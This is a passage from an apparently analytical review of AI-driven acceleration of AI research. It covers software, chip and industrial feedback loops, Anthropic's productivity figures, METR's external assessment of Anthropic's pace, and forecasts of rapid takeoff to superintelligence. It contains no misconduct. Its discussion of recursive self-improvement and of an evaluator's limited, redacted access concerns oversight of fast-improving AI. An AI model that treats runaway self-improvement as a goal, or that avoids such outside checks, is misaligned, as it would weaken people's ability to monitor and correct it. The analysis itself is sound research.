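Here γ is how much one ECI point adds to the work done by each unit of compute that runs AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 0.15 to 0.3, based on older studies of different tasks. The next table uses 0.25 and assumes that AI directs all the experiments:

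| People | Experiments | AI researchers | Rise in effort per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 0.171 |
| None | 50% | 50% | 0.201 |
| 33% | 10% | 57% | 0.157 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.134 |
| 33% | 67% | Almost none | 0.101 |

With no spending on people, the total exceeds 0.154 in both rows. Jaffe and Sherburn find that a fully automated company would cross the threshold for almost any split of its budget as long as γ is above about 0.21, and most of the estimated range for γ is above that value.

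Spending on people changes the result because neither term multiplies it. If a third of the budget goes to salaries, the other two thirds must produce the whole gain, and 0.151 is already slightly too small when it applies to the entire budget. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that the loop then sustains itself only if γ is in the upper half of its range, and that it cannot sustain itself at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The last row is close to the split that Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI in recent years, and a company with that budget would remain below the threshold even if AI chose every experiment. But budgets are changing. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

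The result is fragile even for a fully automated company. The 95% interval for the TasteVal trend runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling. At 8.8, the value in the first row of the table drops from 0.171 to 0.113 and the loop fades. Jaffe and Sherburn assume that γ doesn't already include better choice of experiments. But choosing experiments well is part of what makes one researcher better than another, so they may be counting some of the gain twice. They also assume that the multiplier rises as fast in frontier research as it did on TasteVal's small, clearly scored tasks. When they hid the scoring rule, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by similar proportions. The trend may therefore hold in messier research, even if the multipliers are lower, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

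## How laboratory automation could speed up chips and robots

The software loop runs on a fixed stock of chips, which limits how many experiments a company can do. Better chips, or more of them, would raise that limit, and robotic laboratories could help because chipmaking depends on materials and chemistry. But before a laboratory result makes AI more capable, factories have to use it in making chips and data centres have to install them.

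### From a laboratory result to a training run

Suppose a robotic laboratory finds a compound that insulates better than the one chipmakers now use in transistors. Engineers have to fit it into a manufacturing process with hundreds of steps, where it must survive high temperatures without contaminating the layers around it. They test the process on a pilot line, a small version of the factory. Designers then adapt their chips to the new process, a full-sized factory makes the chips, and technicians install them in a data centre. Only then can AI researchers use them for larger experiments and training runs.

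| Step | Example or typical time | What AI or robots could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Make and test candidate materials | 17 days for the A-Lab's 353 recipes | Planning and handling, but not baking |
| Develop a process and try it on a pilot line | About ten years of research before Intel adopted hafnium-based insulators in 2007 | Analysis and the number of rounds |
| Design and check a chip | One to two years | Most of it |
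| Make the chip in an existing factory | About three months | Very little |
| Build a new chip factory | Three and a half years for TSMC's first plant in Arizona | Construction and installation |
| Build a data centre | Four months for xAI's first in Memphis, inside an existing building, and often more than a year elsewhere | Construction, but not the wait for a grid connection |
| Train a model | Three months or more for the longest runs | Better algorithms can reduce it |

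Pilot production is slow because each test wafer, a disc of silicon that holds the chips, takes about three months to go through the whole process. Ten rounds of changes made one after another would take two and a half years, even if AI planned each round in an hour. Engineers already save time by running only the part of the process they have changed. AI could save more time by reducing the number of rounds needed.

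A new chip that uses existing materials and factories avoids the slowest steps. Suppose designing the chip takes 12 months, making it takes three, installing it takes four and training a model on it takes three, for a total of 22 months. If AI made the design work ten times faster, the total would fall to about 11 months. A new factory would add years, and a new material could add a decade. If a compound discovered in 2026 took as long as hafnium did, it would reach AI chips in the mid-2030s.

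### AI in chip design and materials

AI's first contributions to chips have been in design. In 2021 Google researchers described a system, later named AlphaChip, that arranges the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that can take engineers weeks or months. Google has used its layouts in several generations of its own AI chips. Other chip designers have disputed whether AlphaChip beats good conventional software, because they consider the published comparisons unfair. Layout is also only one stage of design, and a chip must still be checked and manufactured.

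AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs and keeps the ones that score well. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily, and Google put the change into an upcoming chip. It also made one kernel, a small program that runs a basic operation on a chip, 23% faster. This cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by only 1%, since the kernel accounted for a small part of training. Unlike the circuit change, Google could use the faster kernel immediately, because it ran on chips the company already had.

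Materials are further behind. Periodic Labs, a start-up that combines AI with robotic laboratories, said at its launch in 2025 that it was helping a chipmaker with heat dissipation. Its AI agents analyse the chipmaker's experimental data, which could help sooner than a new compound would. Nobody has publicly reported an AI chip that contains a material discovered by a self-driving laboratory. But even an excellent material from the A-Lab's first run in 2023 would probably still be years from production, so the lack of reports isn't strong evidence that such laboratories will fail to find useful chip materials.

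### Three feedback loops

Better chips have long run better chip-design software, as Chan and colleagues point out, so a weak version of this feedback is decades old. Ord traces mathematical models in which AI speeds up the improvement of chips back to Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates the feedback into three loops:

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | What still limits it |
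|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and code | Experiments and training runs | The stock of chips |
| Chip technology | The computing power of each chip | Design, pilot production and manufacture | The number of chip factories |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Building factories, power plants and robots | Energy, materials and land |

The software loop can start first because a company can use a better algorithm the same day it finds it. Better chips would then let the company run more experiments and more AI researchers. But factories can make only a limited number of chips a year, however good the design. The third loop removes that limit by building more factories. It starts last because it needs both AI that can do physical work and the machines to do it with.

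Forethought calls the combination of the first two loops an AI-technology intelligence explosion, and all three together a full-stack intelligence explosion. Either could happen even if software progress alone faded. They would start more gradually but could become very fast. Forethought estimates that effective compute could grow by 20 to 30 factors of ten before reaching physical limits. This estimate describes how far the process could go and is much less useful for predicting the first few years, when the delays in the table matter most.

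### When two weak loops become a strong one

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the growth model used for software to a network of research fields, in which progress in one field raises productivity in the others. For instance, better software provides more AI researchers to work on chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. This technological loop operates alongside an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

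A case with only software and chips shows how this can happen even when neither loop is strong enough alone. Ho and Whitfill estimated returns of 0.96 for software from OpenAI's growth. At that value, each doubling of research effort supports 0.96 of a doubling in software quality without progress slowing.

Chip research has had much better returns. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that research effort on chips rose 18-fold (about four doublings) between 1971 and 2014. In that time, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so r was around 5. If AI does only 5% of chip research, doubling the number of AI researchers adds 0.05 doublings to the total effort, which supports 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 doublings in chip quality.

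Now suppose software quality doubles ten times while chip quality doubles twice. The table shows how many doublings the extra research can support at an undiminished pace:

| Field | Doublings | Supported by better software | Supported by better chips | Total supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10 | 9.6 | 1.9 | 11.5 |
| Chips | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

By itself, software supports only 9.6 of its ten doublings, and chips support only half of one of their two. Both loops would fade. Together, each field gets more research than it needs to keep its pace, so both accelerate. In general, with two fields and no economic loop, growth accelerates if

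b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d),

where a is how strongly software supports itself, d is the same for chips, b is the effect of chips on software and c the effect of software on chips. The right-hand side measures how far the two loops fall short on their own. Here it is 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03, and the left-hand side is 0.96 × 0.25 = 0.24.

The result is less secure if better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need. Dividing the software figure by three, as in the pessimistic version of Ho and Whitfill's estimate, lowers a to 0.32. The right-hand side rises to 0.51 and growth fades. But growth would accelerate again if AI did a little over 8% of chip research instead of 5%. This depends on the r of 5 for chips, which is probably too high, because chipmakers were also spending far more on factories and equipment during those decades.

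Davidson and colleagues' own simulation has more fields and follows recent trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other fields, the model reaches a singularity within six years. They also find that a singularity can still occur when some tasks are hard to automate, if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues caution that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

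Delays are another reason not to take the six years literally. Ord showed that a singularity requires generation times that shrink towards zero, but if a new generation of chips takes two years, only three generations fit into six years. Each generation could still help software improve, but most of the acceleration between generations would have to come from software. The more robust finding is that small contributions from hardware can sustain a software loop that would otherwise slow down.

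### How fast an automated industry could grow

The third loop requires more factories, but a country that keeps building factories today soon runs out of people to work in them. Robots could remove this constraint because factories can make them. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast production could then grow, assuming that AI can do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost and could also control robots.

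The estimate uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Steelmakers, for example, buy ore and electricity, and machinery makers buy steel and electronics. Other tables record the buildings and equipment each industry has. From these Binder calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could produce more of itself, which is named after the mathematician John von Neumann. People now consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. An automated economy could put nearly all its output into growth.

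*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* explains the method in detail. At today's working hours, and counting the cost of robots and computing, the maximum growth rate g is 0.56 a year, which gives a doubling time (ln 2/g) of about 15 months. If machines run for longer, as in a wartime emergency, g rises to 0.79 and the doubling time falls to under 11 months. Both estimates assume that production methods stay the same, except that robots and AI replace the workers.

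Robots add little to the cost. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour worth $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. The cost of computing is much less certain. Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes a million billion operations per second, but the plausible range for the underlying estimate spans a factor of 10,000. Even if robots cost ten times as much and AI workers needed ten times the computing, the economy would double in just over two years at today's working hours.

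Other estimates of the doubling time are shorter. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives four to eight months if production methods are redesigned for robots. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that doubling every month or so is plausible, because factories can usually double their physical capital within weeks or months. Binder's longer estimate is easier to defend because it also includes the power plants, mines and buildings that factories depend on.

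These rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of automated heavy industry. Getting there from today's economy takes longer. In a simplified version, investors spend a share s of current output each year on a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles after

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gκ/s) years,

where κ is the value of the capital needed to produce one unit of output a year. With g at 0.6 and κ at 3, investing 13% of output gives a doubling after about four and a half years. Investing only 0.1% delays it to about twelve and a half, because the automated sector makes up for a small start by compounding.

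*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* works through the transition industry by industry while keeping people's consumption at its current level. Machinery and metals double within months, but electricity and other utilities take much longer:

| Utilities output | Today's working hours | Emergency working hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
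| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Tearing down shops and offices to reuse their parts would save at most a few months. Most existing capital is either in use or, like housing, of little help in building factories.

Robots could build and equip laboratories in the same way, so a growing industrial base could provide many more laboratories. Each reaction would still take as long as before.

An industry that doubles every year would also add less to AI progress than it might seem. By the relationship Cunningham and colleagues used, doubling the compute in a training run adds 4.5 ECI points, while the frontier has recently gained about 14 points a year from chips and software together. AI computing has grown faster than a doubling a year partly by taking a larger share of chip production and investment, and that share can't rise for ever. An automated industry would matter most once the share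 stops rising, when it could keep the chip supply growing faster than human labour could.

### Supply chains, energy and construction

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) look at individual components and factories, assuming that people still run the factories. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Most components are plentiful, but precision reducers, the gear units that let a small motor move a heavy limb, are scarcer. Existing suppliers could support only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every suitable reducer went into them.

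New factories would raise this limit. Denain and Rivière put the fastest construction time at six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months. If robots become useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Urgency seems to speed up this kind of expansion only to a point. Even with wartime funding, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

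The model in Part 2 reaches more than 20 million robots after about four years, which is roughly consistent with the upper end of these forecasts. Robots that help build robots could speed up production further, but only after people have built the first few million. Denain and Rivière's component counts are a better guide to the early years, because an industry-wide average can hide a shortage of one part.

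Construction delays forgo more growth when the economy is growing fast. If capital can grow at 0.8 a year, equipment tied up for two years in an unfinished factory could otherwise have grown about fivefold. Part 2 estimates an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years for an automated economy. That delay lengthens the first doubling of utilities at emergency working hours from 2.4 years to about four. If the delay were a full year and only 30% of output were invested, the first doubling would take 6.7 years.

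Energy slows growth because power plants need a lot of capital and utilities already make up a large part of the economy. Oil is the resource most likely to run short, since building an economy four times today's size would use up most of the reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning so much of it would be disastrous for the climate. Binder calculates that switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at current costs would lengthen the economy's doubling time from about one year to nearly two.

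Jones and Tonetti (2026) raise a more general objection in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Automation has helped mainly by replacing slowly improving workers with rapidly improving machines, and tasks that still improve slowly become weak links that hold back growth. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. This reply holds if most people can learn the remaining task quickly, but much less well if the task takes rare expertise, such as setting up the most advanced chipmaking machines.

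Chips are the most serious possible bottleneck for AI. A commenter on Part 1 argued that chip production could become the main bottleneck because it is very complex and has long lead times. Binder answered that chips make up a small fraction of the capital an automated economy needs and that more investment can compensate for long lead times, but acknowledged that the tables might hide the problem inside a larger industry. A single company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on leading AI chips, and it relies on specialised suppliers for their mirrors and lasers. The tables may well hide this problem, because a shortage of these machines might hold back the supply of computing for AI research while barely slowing the production of steel or robots, which can use simpler chips.

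## How much AI has already sped up AI research

Chip factories take years to build, so nearly everything AI has done to speed up its own development so far has come through software research. Published figures for the speedup range from barely above 1 to 12, largely because they measure different things:

| Quantity | What it counts | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Code written | Lines that engineers add to the company's programs | The extra code may be wordy or unimportant |
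| Uplift | How much more a researcher gets done with AI than without it | The extra ideas may have to wait for chips |
| Experiments run | Training runs and tests that a team completes | The extra experiments may be small or badly chosen |
| Pace of AI progress | How much better models get each year | Benchmarks may not reflect real work |

A company could write eight times as much code as before while its models improve only 1.4 times as fast.

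### Code and output inside the companies

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits of percent before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines of code and not their quality. Its staff don't fully agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by the middle of 2026.

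Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic had long put off this kind of work, presumably because it wasn't worth four years of an engineer's time. The estimate measures the labor the fixes would have required, which may far exceed their value.

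In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower but finds the answer plausible.

Claude also needs less help than it used to. Anthropic estimates that 1% of its research work happened with only high-level supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged the results. These figures show how much work people have handed over, not how much faster the work gets done. Anthropic expects code review to become the bottleneck if engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

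OpenAI's goal for September 2026 was an automated "research intern". Interns carry out projects that other people choose, so this goal also leaves people to set the direction. OpenAI reported a 100-fold increase in the share of its research compute used to run coding models. The increase shows how heavily the company relies on agents, but it does not measure how much they achieve.

### Asking people and timing them

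Programmers can misjudge how AI affects their speed. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers and randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

That result is now out of date, because the models were much weaker than today's and many of the programmers had little practice with them. But it is still relevant that skilled people misjudged even the direction of the effect.

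METR ran a follow-up study with newer models, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the result as a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR considered this an underestimate, because developers who expected AI to help them, and who probably gained most from it, were less willing to join a study that might forbid it. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, says that developers' preference for working with AI eventually made a randomised trial impossible.

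METR surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI between February and April 2026, and Kwa puts the self-reported uplift in METR's survey work at around twofold. Anthropic's staff reported twice that, but they had a stronger model and probably more practice.

METR criticized an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report, for its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. It concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk. The March poll was larger, but respondents still had to estimate how much they would have done without AI, which may be hard for someone who hasn't worked without it for a year.

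### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Kwa tried to avoid self-estimates by starting from the amount of code. Suppose researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, and AI has multiplied their code output by M without helping with anything else. In the simplest economic model, their uplift is

U = M^β.

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, this is √8, or about 2.8.

The estimated uplift hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved much of their time from coding to thinking and planning. They could then have produced eight times the code only if AI made coding over 20 times faster, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of the day coding, and a fivefold speedup is enough to produce eight times the code. Kwa's formula gives an uplift between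 2.75 and 2.91 across this range.

The uplift depends much more on the share of time spent coding before AI. It is 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable.

Some of the eightfold increase in Anthropic's code may come from wordier code. In the early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same factor, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4. Kwa then estimates an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1, using a version of the model in which AI helps less with important code.

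Kwa doubts that wordier code explains more than about a factor of two. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and later to 8 times, and AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that rise. People may also write more code because it has become more fun, or build tools of little value. But the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with reading, planning and analysis. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

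### From uplift to the pace of progress

A researcher who works 2.8 times as fast still shares the same chips with everyone else. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that the speed of research is roughly

uplift^0.55 × compute^0.45,

where compute is measured relative to what the company would have had anyway. An uplift of 2.8 with no extra compute then makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the speed takes an uplift of about 3.5.

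Faster algorithmic research speeds up the improvement of models by a smaller factor, because better algorithms account for only about 54% of the growth in capability, based on Ho and colleagues' figures. If algorithmic research goes 1.8 times as fast and training compute grows at its usual rate, models improve about 1.4 times as fast as before (0.54 × 1.8 + 0.46).

| Uplift | Speed of software research | Overall pace of AI progress |
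|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

These conversions are at issue in a dispute between Redwood Research and Anthropic. In April 2026, Anthropic reported the fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview but said that AI had sped up its progress by "well short of" a doubling. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the fourfold figure, taken literally, would mean Anthropic would do equally well if it lost all AI assistance but its technical staff could fit four hours of work into every hour, including meetings, writing and thinking. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely and would expect powerful AI much sooner if it were true.

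By Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold uplift would slightly more than double the speed of research, so Anthropic's two statements seem to conflict. They fit together better if Anthropic meant the overall pace of AI progress, which would rise by a factor of 1.6. The survey's estimate was probably too high in April, given the record of such surveys, but the low estimate of overall progress doesn't prove that.

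The conversion also depends on how much of AI progress comes from algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is at most about five times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. Kaplan says public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high.

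If algorithms account for 80% of progress rather than 54%, a fourfold uplift makes overall progress 1.9 times as fast, up from 1.6 times, and the uplift needed to double the pace falls from 6.7-fold to 4.4-fold. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Compute can be that important even if algorithms account for most progress, because a company can use fairly little compute to train its models and a great deal to find out how to train them.

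For the same reason, a rise in experiments per researcher would be hard to interpret. Kwa estimates that compute triples each year, so a company with a constant staff could run three times as many experiments of the same size each year without any help from AI. By Greenblatt's formula, this alone would make research about 1.6 times as fast. An estimate of AI's contribution has to exclude growth that the company would have had anyway.

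### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

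Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like". However, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

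| Measurement | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier rate, a figure that includes unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 1.7. He adds that one could argue from the released models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace, but the internal models make that much harder to believe.

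METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its progress, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic's models are also getting close to the maximum score on the tests used to calculate these figures.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

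METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The forum writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that training for reasoning may explain why Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025. OpenAI's models sped up by about as much in 2024, when the company introduced this training on a large scale, but Anthropic's did not speed up then. If Anthropic simply got the same benefit later, coding agents may have had little to do with its faster pace.

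This is a serious alternative. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three of four capability measures and linked it to reasoning models. A late catch-up would also help explain the figure of 1.4, since the earlier period for all developers includes OpenAI's faster progress. But METR saw much more evidence than outsiders have, and it attributes most of the current acceleration to AI after allowing for other causes.

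Future scores should help show whether reasoning training or AI assistance explains Anthropic's jump. If reasoning training does, Anthropic's progress should settle at the new rate, as OpenAI's stayed roughly steady after its jump in 2024. If AI assistance does, the rate should keep rising as the assistants improve, unless new ideas become harder to find just as quickly.

Outsiders can't check METR's explanation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, other intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had seen. It acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

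Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR points out that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. None of this gives much reason to doubt that Anthropic's scores rose faster, but accepting the 80% figure depends almost entirely on trusting METR's judgement.

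METR reports that, as of October, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the details of METR's analysis are redacted.

### The uplift that METR's figures imply

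Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, runs the conversion in reverse, from overall pace to uplift. If AI has doubled the overall pace, algorithmic progress must have become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, because AI didn't speed up the growth of training compute. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the uplift is the square of that range, or about 4 to 9. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

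Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so an uplift that doubles the pace at first will not keep it doubled. This is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff informally report from internal models. The agreement is weak support, since the staff figure is another self-estimate and Cotra considers much higher or lower values plausible.

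METR's own figures are consistent with a smaller uplift. If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it raised the overall pace to about 1.7. If algorithms account for 54% of progress, Greenblatt's formula then gives a required uplift of nearly 5. If the rise is instead measured from the all-developer figure of 1.4, the required uplift is about 2.3, close to Kwa's central estimate of 2.5. Neither result includes Cotra's adjustment for ideas getting harder to find. Kwa's estimate is for the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic had stronger models by October.

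Before the assessment, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's main estimate is well above that range, though the lowest estimate from its alternative analyses is below it.

### The dispute over a factor of two

Small differences around a doubling matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at that rate. To meet it, as Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from compute or other inputs.

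Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

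METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already met that threshold.

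No available measurement can show whether the factor was 1.9 or 2.1. The interval around METR's main estimate includes both, and METR says the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. Crossing the threshold also wouldn't prove that progress had become self-sustaining, because that depends on how much each new model adds to research.

Whether Anthropic has reached its policy's threshold depends as much on the policy's wording as on the measurement. In April, Anthropic wrote of an "AI-attributable doubling", which suggests that AI alone must double the pace. On METR's central figures, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was, less than the required doubling. If the overall pace has to double and AI only has to be the main cause, the overall speedup of 1.9 times is close enough that Anthropic may well have reached the threshold before its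 August report came out.

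## How fast the transition could be

If AI progress doubled in speed, ten years of progress would take five. Forecasts of what happens next differ by far more than a factor of two. Some people expect AI to outperform the best human experts at nearly everything by the end of 2027, while others expect decades of gradual change. They disagree partly because they estimate the same quantities differently and partly because they are forecasting different things.

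### Three paths

In the fastest scenario, software improvements alone produce years of AI progress within months. For this to happen, AI must do nearly all AI research, including choosing the projects, and each improvement must speed up research by more than enough to offset the next one being harder to find. Useful experiments must also stay small compared with the largest training runs, and companies must keep shortening those runs. Using a simulation, Forethought estimated about a 20% chance of ten years of progress within one year once AI does all the research.

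On another path, AI takes over most of the research, but limited computing power or slow experiments restrict the gain. Suppose a shortage of chips caps software research at five times its old speed, while training compute keeps growing as usual. If algorithms account for 54% of progress, AI would then improve 0.54 × 5 + 0.46 ≈ 3.2 times as fast as it has recently. Even at that pace, the best models would gain about 44 ECI points a year, more than the whole gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

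The last path is an uneven transition, in which AI advances quickly in mathematics and code, where a computer can check the results, while medicine, materials and industry change over years. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Models can instead learn from their own attempts, but only where they get quick feedback on whether an attempt worked. In biology that feedback is slow, noisy and expensive. The transition will be uneven only if skill in code transfers poorly to other fields or physical work takes years however skilled the planner is. This path could accompany either of the other two, since AI research could accelerate explosively while hospitals barely change.

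### How the AI Futures Model produces dates

The most detailed attempt to put dates on these possibilities comes from the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within about two years. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates AI progress in three stages:

1. Coding. The model starts from METR's time horizon trend and a guess at the horizon an AI would need to replace a company's entire coding staff. It then adjusts the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that longer horizons get easier to reach.
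2. Research taste. Automated coding speeds up experiments until the company runs short of chips. Progress then depends on how well AI chooses and interprets experiments. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which has the taste of the best human researcher and makes human researchers unnecessary.
3. Self-improvement. AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or the gains fade. Superintelligence here means being further ahead of the best humans than they are ahead of the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

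Each forecaster enters their own ranges for the uncertain quantities, many of which are guesses, and the model runs thousands of simulations.

Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full coding automation, or whether any finite one does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) therefore added a method based on coding uplift. It extrapolates uplift minus one, the extra output that AI provides. If uplift is 2 today and the extra output doubles every six months, uplift will be 3 in six months, 5 in a year and 9 in eighteen months.

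The speed of takeoff depends mostly on whether AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. If it does, progress can accelerate without more chips or better coding, which the group calls a taste-only singularity. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, estimated a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow full coding automation within one year and a 60% chance within three. The simulations alone had given 26% and 43%. Lifland raised both figures because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and production, and because companies with a vast AI workforce could switch to research that needs less compute.

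### TasteVal's trend in the model

Until recently, the model's figure for how fast taste improves was based on judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced it with their measured trend, in which taste has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points since GPT-5.2. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate, from 16 August 2026, was about 8 points per doubling.

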